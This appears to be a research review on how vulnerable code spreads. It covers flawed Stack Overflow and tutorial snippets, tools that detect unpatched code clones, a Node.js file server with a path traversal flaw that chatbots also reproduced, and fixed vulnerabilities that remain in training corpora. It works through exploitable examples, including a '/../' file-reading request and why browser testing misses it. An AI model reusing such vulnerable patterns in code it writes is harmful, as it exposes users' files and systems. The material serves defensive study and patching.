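Reports of Verdi and colleagues' results disagree on how many snippets were vulnerable. In their first preprint, they counted 69 vulnerable snippets of 29 types. The Register's *Surprise! Copying crummy code from Stack Overflow leads to vulnerable GitHub jobs* (2019) described that version, and Jallow and colleagues also cite 69. In the final version, published in 2022, Verdi and colleagues counted 99 snippets of 31 types. Those 99 snippets came from 69 answers, since one answer can contain several snippets or several versions of the same one.

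One of these answers, which had more than 174,000 views, gives a function that generates random text. The function writes a closing zero one position past the length the caller requests. If the caller has reserved only that much memory, the zero overwrites whatever comes next.

Not all of the 99 are this clear. The most common label was "bad coding practices", a category for careless code that may not be exploitable by itself. The three main reviewers often disagreed at first, with an agreement score of 0.26 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so a larger group settled the cases by majority vote.

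The researchers found 2,859 links from GitHub files to the 69 answers with vulnerable snippets. The paper's summary reports this as the number of GitHub projects that reused the snippets, but a file can link to an answer without containing the flawed code. The researchers checked 287 files that seemed to contain it and classed 253 (88%) as still vulnerable and 34 as fixed.

At least some of the 34 developers had made their own corrections. One wrote in a comment that the code was an improved version of the Stack Overflow answer. Jallow and colleagues could have missed repairs like this. Some of the 34 may also have fixed the flaw while pasting the code, in which case their projects were never vulnerable.

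Verdi and colleagues sent 174 reports to the affected projects and got only 15 replies. Nobody disputed the flaws, but only two developers said they had fixed theirs. Eight chose to leave the code alone because they didn't expect it to be exposed online. Jallow and colleagues probably had more success because they contacted popular projects and mostly wrote directly to the maintainers or security teams, whereas Verdi and colleagues filed their reports with a script.

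### Copies of a tutorial, or the same bad habit?

Developers also learn from tutorials and code-sharing sites, and a flawed snippet can appear in several places. For example, the insecure Node.js file server that *Eradicating the Unseen* (2025) describes also appeared in two Stack Overflow questions.

In *Leveraging Flawed Tutorials for Seeding Large-Scale Web Vulnerability Discovery*, Unruh, Shastry and colleagues (2017) made six Google searches for help with PHP, a language for building websites, and reviewed the first five results of each. Nine of the 30 tutorials contained vulnerable code. Six of the nine allowed SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the site runs them.

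The researchers then searched 64,415 PHP projects for code with the same structure as the flawed passages, ignoring variable names and the wording of text. They found 820 matches and confirmed by hand that 117 were vulnerable. Only eight of the 117 were replicas of tutorial code, all from the same tutorial and all in projects with few or no stars.

The other 109 may include altered copies, but many could come from programmers who independently picked up the same insecure pattern. One search based on an SQL injection flaw found a path traversal flaw, because both pieces of code passed a visitor's input straight to a sensitive function. Correcting the tutorial might have prevented some later copies, but it would not have helped programmers who had never read it.

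### Findings that change with the site

The security of code on Stack Overflow changes as users add and edit answers, so a study can become outdated within a few years. Jallow and Bugiel repeated six earlier studies on newer data and got substantially different results for four of them. The findings of the other two, both about the misuse of encryption functions in Java, still held.

The four that changed include the C/C++ study by Zhang and colleagues and a study of Python answers by Akond Rahman and colleagues. Another tested DICOS, a program by Hong, Woo and Lee that looks for insecure snippets by examining how posts have changed.

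| Study | Measure | Original | Repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Flawed C/C++ snippets that nobody had revised | 69% | 81% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Flawed snippets that improved after three or more revisions | 42% | 7% |
| Akond Rahman and colleagues | Python questions with at least one insecure answer | 18% | 5% |
| Hong, Woo and Lee | Posts flagged by DICOS that were really insecure | 91% | 11% |

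The Python comparison is the most reliable of these because Jallow and Bugiel first ran the original program on the original data and got the same numbers. The drop to 5% therefore probably reflects changes in the posts. In the same comparison, though, the number of snippets open to code injection more than doubled.

The other differences may come partly from the methods. For the C/C++ study, Jallow and Bugiel used a newer version of the scanner and skipped a step that had filtered out other languages. They attribute the poor result for DICOS to changes on the site, but when they ran its published code on data from the original period, it flagged 26,550 posts, not the 12,458 originally reported. Whatever caused that discrepancy could also explain some of the drop from 91% to 11%.

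Jallow and colleagues' count of outdated snippets relies mainly on data from the end of 2020. The count for the same projects would probably be higher today, because a pasted snippet that nobody updates goes out of date as soon as someone edits the answer.

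## How do tools find copies that were never patched?

Tools find unpatched copies by comparing a program's code with a collection of known vulnerable functions. The simplest tools recognise only exact copies, while newer ones also recognise renamed or rewritten copies. Tools that tolerate more changes are more likely to mistake a patched copy for a vulnerable one, because a patch is itself a change to the code, often a very small one. In one test on Linux and Redis, 76% of the copies that four tools reported as vulnerable were false alarms, and most of those were already patched. A flaw that an AI coding assistant writes from scratch may share no text with any known vulnerable function, so most of these tools would probably miss it.

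### Four versions of one function

The function `read_name`, with its missing length check, shows what each method can recognise:

```c
void read_name(const char *msg, size_t len) {
    char buf[64];
    memcpy(buf, msg, len);
    store(buf, len);
}
```

The upstream patch adds `if (len > sizeof buf) return;` before the `memcpy` line. The chat server still has an exact copy of the vulnerable version, and the printer driver has a renamed one:

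```c
void get_label(const char *input, size_t n) {
    char label[64];
    memcpy(label, input, n);
    store(label, n);
}
```

Suppose a mail program also has a copy, in which the developer kept the names but added the line `log_size(len);` before `memcpy`. An ideal tool would report all three copies but not the patched function.

### ReDeBug: matching lines of text

ReDeBug, the tool that Jang and colleagues used to search Debian and Ubuntu, starts from the patch. A patch file lists the lines to add and delete, usually with three unchanged lines on each side. ReDeBug drops the added lines, which leaves the code as it was before the fix. It then removes spaces, comments and curly brackets and converts everything to lower case. For `read_name`, this leaves four lines of text.

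ReDeBug slides a four-line window over this text, one line at a time, so a ten-line passage has seven windows and `read_name` has only one. Three hash functions turn each window into three numbers.

ReDeBug processes every file it searches in the same way and records the results in a Bloom filter, a row of bits that all start at 0. Each number gives a position in the row, and ReDeBug sets the bit there to 1. To look for the vulnerable window, it checks that window's three positions. If any bit is still 0, the file can't contain the window. If all three are 1, the file probably contains it, but other windows may have set the same bits, so ReDeBug compares the text before reporting a match. With this shortcut, one computer completed the whole search for 1,634 pieces of vulnerable code in less than three hours.

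ReDeBug matches the chat server's copy and correctly skips the patched function, where the new line interrupts the window. But the logging line in the mail program's copy also interrupts the window, so ReDeBug misses that copy. It misses the printer driver's copy too, because every line there is different. Bowman and Huang's *VGRAPH* describes a real case in tcpdump, a program for inspecting network traffic, where one unrelated line next to the flaw kept ReDeBug from detecting a vulnerable version.

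### VUDDY: fingerprinting whole functions

VUDDY, by Kim and Lee, tolerates renaming. It takes the body of each function and replaces parameters, local variables, data types and function calls with the placeholders FPARAM, LVAR, DTYPE and FUNCCALL. It then removes spaces and comments and converts the text to lower case. The bodies of `read_name` and `get_label` both become:

```text
dtypelvar[64];funccall(lvar,fparam,fparam);funccall(lvar,fparam);
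```

The fingerprint consists of this text's length, 65 characters, and its hash. VUDDY compares hashes only between functions of equal length, which makes the search fast. It reports the copies in the chat server and the printer driver but misses the one in the mail program, whose body has 82 characters. The patched body has 93 characters, so VUDDY never compares it with the vulnerable one.

Kim and Lee excluded copies with added or removed statements because a single added statement may be the patch. VUDDY also keeps fixed values, since some patches change only a number. It would therefore miss the printer driver's copy if the developer had enlarged the buffer from 64 to 128. VUDDY leaves out functions with fewer than 50 characters after this processing, because short functions are rarely vulnerable by themselves.

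Kim and Lee compared the two tools on an Android phone's software. VUDDY reported 206 vulnerable clones, and they found no false alarms among them. ReDeBug reported 245, of which 43 were false alarms. Some of these involved trivial edits, such as a changed comment, and at least one involved a function that already had the patch. VUDDY found 25 copies that ReDeBug missed, mostly because VUDDY uses placeholders. ReDeBug found 21 that VUDDY missed because someone had changed a distant part of the function.

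VUDDY and ReDeBug do much worse on altered copies. Bowman and Huang tested them on older and newer versions of functions from eight projects. VUDDY found 34% of the vulnerable functions that differed from the known version, and ReDeBug found 62%. Bowman and Huang's own tool, VGraph, found 77%. It records relationships between parts of the code, such as which check comes before which call, and looks for the ones that appear only in the vulnerable version and the ones that only the patch adds.

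### SRCVUL: measuring program slices

A program slice is the set of statements connected with one variable. SRCVUL, which Alomari, Vendome and Gyawali (2025), in *A Slicing-Based Approach for Detecting and Patching Vulnerable Code Clones*, introduced, finds the variables in the lines that a patch changed and builds a slice for each. It then describes each slice with four numbers, all divided by the number of lines in the function:

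1. how many variables' records it combined to make the slice
2. how many statements the slice contains
3. how many other variables and functions the slice involves
4. how many lines separate its first and last statements

The patch for `read_name` changes a line that contains `len`. The vulnerable version has five lines, including the closing bracket. The slice for `len` consists of the first, third and fourth lines and involves two functions, so the four numbers are (0.2, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6). The printer driver's copy has the same numbers, because names don't affect them.

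SRCVUL compares slices by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers have the same proportions, and reports a match at 0.8 or more. The mail program's copy scores 0.997 against the vulnerable version, so SRCVUL finds it. But the patched function scores 0.994 and would also count as a match. The four numbers in each list describe the shape of the code and contain almost no information about whether the length check is there.

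Alomari and colleagues report that 91% of SRCVUL's detections were correct and that it found 75% of the vulnerabilities in four programs. These figures are hard to rely on because they took the correct answers largely from the tool's own database. They counted a match with a database entry as correct, and they assumed that each tested program contained every vulnerability the database listed for it. Bui and colleagues later ran SRCVUL on ten other projects and got millions of reports. They checked a random sample of 100 and found no vulnerable clones.

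### VulCoCo: asking a language model

VulCoCo, by Bui and colleagues, first uses an embedding model to turn each function into a list of numbers, so that functions with similar code or purposes get similar lists. It compares these lists with those of known vulnerable functions and keeps the close matches, but drops any that are closer to the patched version. It then prompts a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, with each remaining function, the vulnerable original and its patched version to determine whether the same flaw is still there.

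Nobody can calculate an embedding by hand, but all three copies of `read_name` should pass the first stage. The patched function should not, because it is identical to the version VulCoCo treats as safe. The language model can then detect that none of the copies checks the length.

| Method | Exact copy | Renamed copy | Copy with a logging line | Patched function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReDeBug | Reported | Missed | Missed | Not reported |
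| VUDDY | Reported | Reported | Missed | Not reported |
| SRCVUL | Reported | Reported | Reported | Wrongly reported |
| VulCoCo | Probably reported | Probably reported | Probably reported | Probably not reported |

To test VulCoCo on all four types of clone, Bui and colleagues took 100 vulnerable functions and their patched versions and made five clones of each, giving 1,000 clones, half of them vulnerable. For each vulnerable function, each tool ranked the clones it rated most likely to have the same flaw. On average, VulCoCo filled 68% of the top five places correctly, compared with 32% for MOVERY, the next-best tool. VulCoCo still scored 63% without the language model, so most of its accuracy came from the first stage.

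VulCoCo found 248 vulnerable clones that neither MOVERY nor FIRE, another recent tool, had found:

| Clone type | Vulnerable clones in the test | Found only by VulCoCo |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 (exact) | 100 | 28 |
| Type 2 (renamed) | 100 | 42 |
| Type 3 (statements changed) | 200 | 126 |
| Type 4 (rewritten) | 100 | 52 |

These numbers are minimums for VulCoCo because they exclude the clones that another tool also found. VulCoCo therefore detected at least 52% of the rewritten clones, which share the least text with the original. This result may overstate VulCoCo's performance, though, because Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all the Type 2, 3 and 4 clones that it later judged.

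VulCoCo was less accurate on the ten real projects. Two reviewers checked its reports and those of the other tools:

| Tool | Real vulnerable clones | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| VulCoCo | 127 | 98 |
| ReDeBug | 18 | 24 |
| FIRE | 17 | 0 |
| MOVERY | 11 | 12 |

The paper reports that VulCoCo found every vulnerable clone, but the reviewers looked only at code that at least one tool had reported. The count therefore excludes any copy that all the tools missed.

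In some of the false alarms, the language model misidentified what the patch had fixed and flagged something else that looked risky. For example, one patch in image-processing code only changed a data type. The model flagged a similar function in Aseprite, a drawing program, because of how that function read from an array, which was unrelated to the patch.

A correct match can also be unimportant in practice. Maintainers closed 89 of the 400 patches that Bui and colleagues submitted, mostly because the project never used the vulnerable function. But the submissions led to 15 new CVEs, so some copies were serious enough for a public record.

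### Patched copies that look vulnerable

A patch may change so little that the fixed code still looks like a vulnerable clone. *Similar but Patched Code Considered Harmful* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of CVE-2022-1975, a flaw in the Linux kernel. The fix changed only one argument in the function, from `GFP_KERNEL` to `GFP_ATOMIC`. Placeholders can make this worse. VUDDY replaces every data type with the same word, so it would probably give the two versions of the image-processing code the same fingerprint.

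Safe code can be identical to the vulnerable version. In 2019, Linux developers fixed CVE-2019-19073 by adding code to free a block of memory that the program did not seem to free. They removed the fix seven months later because another function was already freeing that memory. The code now matches the original "vulnerable" function exactly, so comparing the text alone cannot show that it is safe.

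Tan and colleagues measured how often such cases cause false reports. They ran ReDeBug, VUDDY, a tool called MVP and a simple hash comparison on nine versions of the Linux kernel and the Redis database. Three security professionals checked the 470 reports and found that 358 were false.

The team also built a filter called FVF. For each report, FVF looks up the lines that the official patch added and deleted. It then checks whether earlier changes to the reported function include the same edits in the same order, allowing for different names. If they do, the project has already applied the patch, and FVF discards the report. This works even if someone later removed or rewrote the fix.

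| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 470 | 237 |
| Real vulnerable clones | 112 | 112 |
| False alarms | 358 | 125 |
| Share of reports that were false | 76% | 53% |

FVF removed 233 false alarms and no real vulnerabilities. More than half of the removed reports involved patches that developers had later reversed. The paper gives the false-alarm rate after filtering as 26.6%, but that is the 125 remaining false alarms divided by the original 470 reports. Only 237 reports remain after filtering, and just over half of them are false alarms.

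In 90 of the 125 remaining cases, the function had never received the patch but was safe because of how the rest of the program used it. The other 35 were trivial matches from ReDeBug. FVF also can't find a fix when a developer pastes in a version that upstream has already fixed, because it searches the project's own history, which doesn't contain that fix.

A raw count of matches can therefore be several times higher than the number of vulnerable copies, depending on the project. Every report about the newest Linux kernel in the test was false, presumably because its maintainers had already dealt with the known flaws. In Birdisle, a modified version of Redis, 49 of MVP's 53 reports were real. The phone software Kim and Lee tested probably also contained many unpatched functions, since phone makers tend to use older kernels. That would help explain why VUDDY had no false alarms there but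 many on Linux.

A tool's accuracy also depends on the quality of its vulnerability database. Bowman and Huang traced 90 of VUDDY's 117 false alarms in their main test to two CVEs. VUDDY's database had probably linked at least one of these CVEs to the wrong commit.

Reid and colleagues counted three million copied files by matching their hashes. This largely avoids the problem of small patches, because changing even one character gives a file a different hash.

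Tan and colleagues found that 40% of 1,081 projects contained at least one patched function that resembles a known flaw. They then gave 6,827 of these functions to detectors trained on examples of vulnerable and safe code. Two of the detectors, LineVul and a version of VulBERTa, wrongly flagged nearly all of the C and C++ functions, so their training had not taught them to recognise the patch.

### Flaws that a model writes from scratch

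ReDeBug or VUDDY can find a near-verbatim copy of a known vulnerable function whether a person or an AI coding assistant wrote it. But if an assistant writes its own loop and leaves out the length check, the code may share no fingerprint with `read_name`. FVF couldn't help interpret a match either, because newly written code has no change history.

Of these tests, Bui and colleagues' 1,000 clones are the closest to AI-written code, since a language model wrote 800 of them. But the model wrote those 800 by altering particular functions, so each had an original for VulCoCo to find. A developer who asks an assistant for a new feature doesn't supply an original. VulCoCo might still flag the resulting code, but only if its collection contained a function that did much the same job and had the same flaw.

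Some evidence suggests that AI-written code in real projects rarely matches a fixed collection of examples. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) searched five open-source projects with a detector for code that a model had probably written, then compared that code with GPTCloneBench, a collection of AI-written clones. Nothing matched in two of the projects. In the other three, the share that matched was mostly below 1% and never above 3.09%. This evidence is indirect because GPTCloneBench isn't a list of vulnerabilities, and the detector may have misjudged who wrote the code.

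AI models repeat some of their own flaws across the programs they write. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) examined web applications written by six models and found that certain visible features often came with the same hidden flaw on the server, with a recurrence rate of 51% for Gemini-3 Pro. Nearly half of the flaws from another model, Composer, persisted when the researchers substantially reworded the request. The same pairings of feature and flaw also appeared in unrelated kinds of application. A tester could therefore predict some flaws from the model and the requested feature, without any matching text.

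Tools can also search for the unsafe behaviour itself. In *The History Is the Detector*, Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) turned 2,710 past security fixes into 1,033 general rules. One rule combines 13 CVEs from different Python projects, all of which passed outside data to the operating system's command line without first making the data safe. Their system, BugStone-E2E, finds every call to a relevant function in a program and discards the clearly harmless ones. AI agents then check the remaining calls against the rule.

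In 14 real-world programs, BugStone-E2E reported 2,933 possible flaws. It obtained evidence for 644 by running the program, for example by making it crash. The others may still be real, because the system couldn't always set up a working test. Rules like these should work equally well on code written by a person or a model, but Wu and colleagues limited them to flaws visible near a function call, so the rules would miss mistakes in a program's overall design.

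Static analysers, which check code against general rules without running it, also don't need an original to compare, but they have performed poorly on AI-written code. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) found that the analyser Semgrep flagged only 32.4% of the applications that DeepSeek-V4.1-flash had written and the researchers could successfully attack. On a second set of tasks, analysers caught at least 80% of the insecure programs, but the researchers had chosen those tasks because analysers flag their solutions. Overall, a flag was barely better than chance at indicating insecure code.

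Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, show how overall totals can hide such errors. They reviewed 1,080 AI-written samples and judged 61% secure. Semgrep rated almost the same share secure (60%), but only 65% of its reports on individual samples were correct. For CodeQL, another analyser, 61% of reports were correct.

Language models can also review code directly. In *Broken by Default* (2026), five models reviewed code they had written and found 70 of 89 proven flaws, or 79%. Mistral Large found all 17 of its own, while GPT-4o found 12 of 18. All 89 cases were real flaws, so the result doesn't show how often the models would wrongly flag safe code.

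*Secure Coding with AI* (Sami, 2025) tested models on code from real conversations between developers and GPT models. The sample contained 56 vulnerabilities in C, C++ and C#. The models detected and repaired roughly half of them in October 2024, and 75–80% in newer tests by September 2025. Current models may well do better, but Sami also found that models sometimes gave confident, wrong answers that an inexperienced developer could easily accept.

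## How did one insecure file server spread from a 2010 post to chatbots?

Developers copied or rewrote the same insecure file server for about 15 years, and chatbots later wrote it too. *Eradicating the Unseen*, by Jafar Akhoundali and three colleagues, traces the code from a 2010 post on GitHub to Mozilla's documentation, Stack Overflow and programming courses, and confirms the flaw in 1,756 public projects. When the researchers asked chatbots for the same kind of program, 76 of 80 answers were vulnerable. The chatbots may have learned the flaw from these copies, but the study doesn't prove it, because the insecure version is also the most obvious way to write the program.

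### How the server exposes files outside its folder

A static file server sends visitors files from one folder on a computer, such as the pages and pictures of a website. This one runs on Node.js, which lets programmers use JavaScript outside a browser. Two lines decide which file to send:

```js
const uri = url.parse(request.url).pathname;
const filename = path.join(process.cwd(), uri);
```

The first line takes the part of the web address that names the file. The second attaches it to the path of the folder in which the server is running. In a file path, two dots mean "go up one folder", and `path.join` follows that instruction. Suppose the server runs in `/home/shop/public`:

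| Requested path | File the server opens |
|---|---|
| `/photo.jpg` | `/home/shop/public/photo.jpg` |
| `/../accounts.txt` | `/home/shop/accounts.txt` |

The accounts file is outside the public folder, but nothing in the code stops the server from sending it. This flaw is called path traversal (CWE-22). An attacker can use it to read any file the server program has permission to read, including files that contain passwords. Some versions of the code also load a whole file into memory before sending it, so a request for an endless file can crash the server.

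The repair is short. The current version of Mozilla's page, MDN's *Node.js server without a framework*, serves files from a folder called `static` and checks that the final path still begins with that folder's path:

```js
const pathTraversal = !filePath.startsWith(STATIC_PATH);
```

If the check fails, the visitor gets a "not found" page. Even this version isn't quite complete, because it compares only the opening characters and would also accept a neighbouring folder called `static-old`.

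### From a Gist to Mozilla, Stack Overflow and courses

The oldest copy that Akhoundali and colleagues found is ryanflorence's *Node.JS static file web server*, a Gist (a GitHub page for sharing a short piece of code). It was unusually popular for a Gist, with 543 stars and 204 forks.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2010 | The Gist appears |
| 2012 | A commenter warns that the code is vulnerable |
| 2014 | Another commenter repeats the warning, and someone else tests the code and calls it safe |
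| 2015 | The same pattern appears in Mozilla's community documentation and on Stack Overflow |
| 2016 | It appears under a second Stack Overflow question, where a developer suspects the flaw but can't confirm it |
| 2018 | A commenter on the Gist warns again |
| 2020 | Another user replies that the 2018 commenter doesn't understand the code |
| 2022 | Mozilla's page gets a fix |

One of the two Stack Overflow pages had more than 758,000 views and the other more than 88,000. Users edited the 2015 answer several times without removing the flaw, and Mozilla's correction had no effect on either page. Jallow and Bugiel found that security comments across Stack Overflow seldom lead to a correction, so these two pages are not unusual.

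The Gist's readers did correct other mistakes. They repeatedly pointed out that the program no longer worked because Node.js had renamed a function it used. In 2016 one reader posted a new version with the words "Fixed the whole code", but it had the same security flaw. Anyone who ran the old code would notice the renamed function at once, but the flaw makes no difference to ordinary visitors. ryanflorence's original still contains both the old function name and the flaw.

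Akhoundali and colleagues also found the code in several Node.js courses. The number of vulnerable projects grew until 2017 and then again from 2019, when a popular free course came out. The researchers suggest that the course may have contributed to the later growth but say this needs more evidence. GitHub was also growing, so the number of vulnerable projects would probably have risen anyway.

### Why developers thought the code was safe

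Developers probably misjudged the code because they tested it with a web browser. When someone types an address that contains "..", the browser shortens it before sending the request, so the server never receives the dots. The server looks for an ordinary file inside its folder and reports that the file doesn't exist, and the tester concludes that the server blocked the attack. The command-line program curl, which developers often use for such tests, does the same by default. An attacker can use a program that sends the address unchanged.

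A similar flaw in another Node.js server supports this explanation. Corgea's *@hono/node-server cannot handle "double dots" in URL* notes that modern browsers and recent versions of curl resolve the dots themselves and warns that other programs may not.

Browser testing may not explain every dismissal. The user who rejected the warning in 2020 argued that `path.join` could not produce a path outside the server's folder. That is wrong whatever program sends the request, and Akhoundali later replied on the Gist with a one-line demonstration that it can. Akhoundali and colleagues argue in their paper that a working demonstration could have settled the matter much earlier. The earlier commenters had described the attack without showing that it worked.

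In a 2020 discussion on GitHub, a warning got a different response. A user pointed out that another project's example code did not check the requested address and that people were likely to copy it. The maintainer agreed and suggested adding a check.

### From 40,546 projects to 1,756 confirmed flaws

Akhoundali and colleagues first noticed the pattern in two prominent projects, each of which received a CVE. To find others, they built a program that searched GitHub, tested what it found and prepared fixes. GitHub returns at most 1,000 results for a code search, so the program kept adding search terms to split the results into smaller groups.

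| Stage | Remaining |
|---|---|
| Projects with the right keywords | 40,546 |
| Files in those projects | 41,870 |
| Files that the static analyser Semgrep flagged | 8,397 |
| Files that the program could run automatically | 4,489 |
| Files with a confirmed, exploitable flaw | 1,756 |

For the last stage, the researchers ran each server in an isolated environment, put a file of random text outside its public folder and tried to fetch that file over the web. They counted a server as vulnerable only if it returned the text, a stricter test than the file matching by Reid and colleagues. The paper calls the 1,756 both files and projects, but 36 projects had two vulnerable files each, so the number of projects may be slightly lower.

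The simplest form of the attack worked on all but seven of the 1,756, so hardly any had even a partial defence. The researchers could also crash the server in 484 cases by requesting an endless file. The median severity score was 9.1 out of 10, which counts as critical. That score describes the possible damage if strangers can reach the server, but some maintainers said they used theirs only for development or testing.

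The true number of vulnerable projects is almost certainly higher. The researchers manually ran the 30 most popular projects that their program could not start, and nine were vulnerable. If the same proportion held for all 3,908 files that failed to run, nearly 1,200 of them would be vulnerable, although popular projects may not be typical. The search also left out forks. The most popular vulnerable project had more than 5,200 forks, most of which probably had the flaw too.

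### 1,600 patches and 63 repaired projects

The program prompted GPT-4 to write a patch for each vulnerable server. When the researchers asked chatbots only to remove the flaw, the answers often changed unrelated code, and some created a new vulnerability. They therefore specified that the patch should reject any request containing two consecutive dots. This check can block a legitimate file whose name contains two consecutive dots, but it is easy to review and works on Windows and Unix-like systems. Most patches added five lines. GPT-4 often needed a second attempt, and the program allowed up to 20.

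GPT-4 produced 1,600 patches that passed the automatic checks, but most never reached the affected projects. Leiden University's *Vulnerability in open-source code has been floating around for 15 years* (2025) reports that around 1,600 projects "have already been patched". According to the paper, the researchers had repaired these only in their own copies. They knew of 63 public repairs, or 3.6% of the confirmed cases.

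| How the researchers made contact | Projects | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Privately, for very popular projects | 31 | 13 (42%) |
| By submitting a patch publicly | 433 | 50 (11.5%) |
| Total | 464 | 63 (14%) |

The researchers did not contact most of the unpopular or abandoned projects. They were cautious about announcing the flaw in public, since an attacker could watch which projects they wrote to. They first asked the maintainers of many of the less popular projects for a private way to discuss a security problem. Of the 245 projects they asked, 70 reacted.

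Of the 433 projects that received a public patch, 363 had neither accepted nor closed it. Maintainers closed 24 of the patches, four of them because they preferred to write their own fix. One of those four maintainers ran a web development course at a leading US university and corrected the code in a newer version of the course material. Two other maintainers mistook the report for spam. Very popular projects may have had a higher success rate partly because they were contacted privately and individually, and partly because they are better maintained. The study can't separate the two effects.

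### What the chatbots wrote

Akhoundali and colleagues then tested whether chatbots would write the same flaw. They asked for a static file server that used no third-party libraries. In some conversations they asked for a secure server from the start. In others they mentioned security only after the chatbot had answered, when they told it to make the code secure. They repeated each conversation ten times per chatbot and tried to attack every program it wrote.

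| Request | Vulnerable programs out of 80 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 76 | 95% |
| Follow-up request to secure the code | 42 | 52.5% |
| Security requested from the start | 56 | 70% |

At ten answers per chatbot, the eighty answers would have come from eight chatbots, if each mode of a product counts as a separate chatbot. They included GPT-3.5 and the "creative", "balanced" and "precise" modes of Microsoft's Copilot. Cyber Security News, in *New Study Uncovers Vulnerable Code Pattern*, also lists GPT-4, Claude and Gemini.

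With so few chatbots, one or two can strongly affect the totals. GPT-3.5 and Copilot's balanced mode never wrote a secure server. Without them, the share of vulnerable servers would be 93% when the request did not mention security, 37% after a follow-up and 60% when the original request included security. Asking for security helped the other six chatbots considerably, but they still often wrote vulnerable servers.

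The follow-up request may have worked better because the chatbot had a finished program to examine, though the researchers did not test this. Only Copilot's creative mode did better when asked for security at the start.

The ban on third-party libraries probably made the task riskier than many real requests. A developer who allows them may get a server built on an established library, which usually handles the requested path itself. The test therefore shows what the chatbots wrote when they had to handle the path in their own code, not how often people who ask for a website get this flaw.

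All these models are old, and nobody appears to have repeated the test with the same prompts on 2026 models. In the closest substitute, *Smarter, but Not Safer*, Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues gave 12 models 119 coding tasks covering 31 types of weakness and ran attacks on the results. Path traversal failures gradually became less common from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.2 and from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, but Meta's Llama models did not improve. Each task was to write a single function from a description of what it should do, so the failure rates can't be compared directly with the 95% for the file server. GPT-5.2, the newest model in the study, dates from December 2025, and the researchers had turned its reasoning off.

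Path traversal also appeared in a security company's test of seven GPT, Claude and Gemini models, even when prompts asked for secure code, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Popular LLMs Found to Produce Vulnerable Code by Default*. CyberScoop reports that the average model passed about 56% of the security company Veracode's tests across all types of weakness in 2026, and that GPT 5.5 came closer to 70%.

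### Did the chatbots learn the flaw from the Gist?

Akhoundali's explanation, in the article by Leiden University, is "garbage in, garbage out": models train on public code, including insecure code, and reproduce its mistakes. This is plausible because the pattern was on popular pages for years, and the chatbots' training data very likely included some of them. But the researchers tested only whether the chatbots' programs were vulnerable. They did not compare the programs' text with the Gist or examine any model's training data. The paper leaves open whether GitHub projects or teaching materials had more influence.

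The chatbots could also have produced the flaw without seeing the Gist or any copy of it. A file server has to combine a folder with a requested address and open the result. The shortest code that does this is insecure, but it works for every normal request. The textbook *Eloquent JavaScript* builds a file server with the same weakness, but puts a dot in front of the requested path instead of using `path.join`. Its author left the flaw in on purpose as an exercise for readers, which suggests that he expected beginners to find the insecure version natural.

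Several published file servers have also had the flaw. Two small npm packages, static-html-server and mfrs, received CVEs for it in 2018, according to GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* and GCVE's *CWE 22*. The CVE descriptions give only the flaw and its effect, so it is unclear from them whether the developers copied from the Gist or one of its descendants, or made the same mistake independently.

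Some of the 1,756 projects are surely copies, but others, like some of the PHP matches that Unruh and colleagues found, may have been written independently with the same kind of flaw. The researchers who found the 1,756 projects searched for the names of standard Node.js functions, which any programmer writing this kind of server would use, and they noted that variable names and coding style differed between projects.

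A more direct test would be to check chatbots' output for details that have nothing to do with how the server works, such as the Gist's startup message or its default port number, 8888. If a chatbot often reproduced several of these together, copying would be a much better explanation than coincidence. Researchers could also train two small models on the same data, except with the insecure file servers removed for one of them, and compare what the models write.

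The answer would affect which remedy is likely to work. If the chatbots mainly reproduce code from particular pages, correcting those pages or removing them from the training data should reduce the flaw. If they write the flawed code because it is the simplest code that works, fixing every copy of the Gist would change little, and the models would need training to write code that checks the path.

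## Do training sets keep vulnerable code that has since been fixed?

Public training sets do keep vulnerable code that has since been fixed. The Stack v2 is a large collection of public code for training language models. In its smaller, cleaned version, Jahanshahi and Mockus found 19,944 files that somebody had later changed to fix a known vulnerability. That is only about one file in 4,400, but the count leaves out every flaw that nobody has fixed or given a CVE. The makers of the leading commercial models don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't make the same count there.

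### How old versions get into a corpus

After a patch, the old version of a file stays public in the project's history, in forks and in unpatched copies. Anyone who collects code on a large scale is therefore likely to pick up both the flawed and the fixed version.

The number of old versions in a training set depends partly on what its makers download. In *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) took only the latest commit from each repository's main branch, as Software Heritage had recorded it by September 2023. If upstream had fixed `read_name` by then, the flawed version could not come from upstream's main branch, but it could still come from the chat server, whose latest version had the old function. They also included pull requests (proposed changes to a project), which contain code from before and after the change.

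ByteDance's *Seed-Coder* (2025) describes a corpus that uses much more history, with 74 million commits from 140,000 repositories. The model is trained to predict the new code from a description of each change and some of the old code. An old version may do little harm in this form because the model learns to replace it, whereas a flawed file that appears alone has nothing to mark it as flawed.

### How duplicates change the share of flawed code

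Suppose an upstream project has fixed a file, and *c* other projects copied it before the fix. If a share *r* of those copies now has the fixed version, the flawed share of all the files is

c × (1 − r) / (c + 1).

Corpus makers usually remove duplicates, which changes the result. If they remove only exact duplicates, one flawed and one fixed file remain. If they also remove near-duplicates, usually only one file remains, since a small patch leaves the two versions almost identical. These invented cases show the effect:

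| Copies | Copies repaired | Flawed share, all files kept | Exact duplicates removed | Near-duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 60% | 50% | 0% or 100% |
| 99 | 33 | 66% | 50% | 0% or 100% |
| 99 | 3 | 96% | 50% | 0% or 100% |
| 99 | 66 | 33% | 50% | 0% or 100% |

When all files stay in the corpus, the share of repaired copies matters much more than the number of copies. In earlier counts, that share ranged from 3% to 47%, depending on which copies the researchers included. If the corpus makers remove near-duplicates, whether the vulnerable code remains depends on which file they keep.

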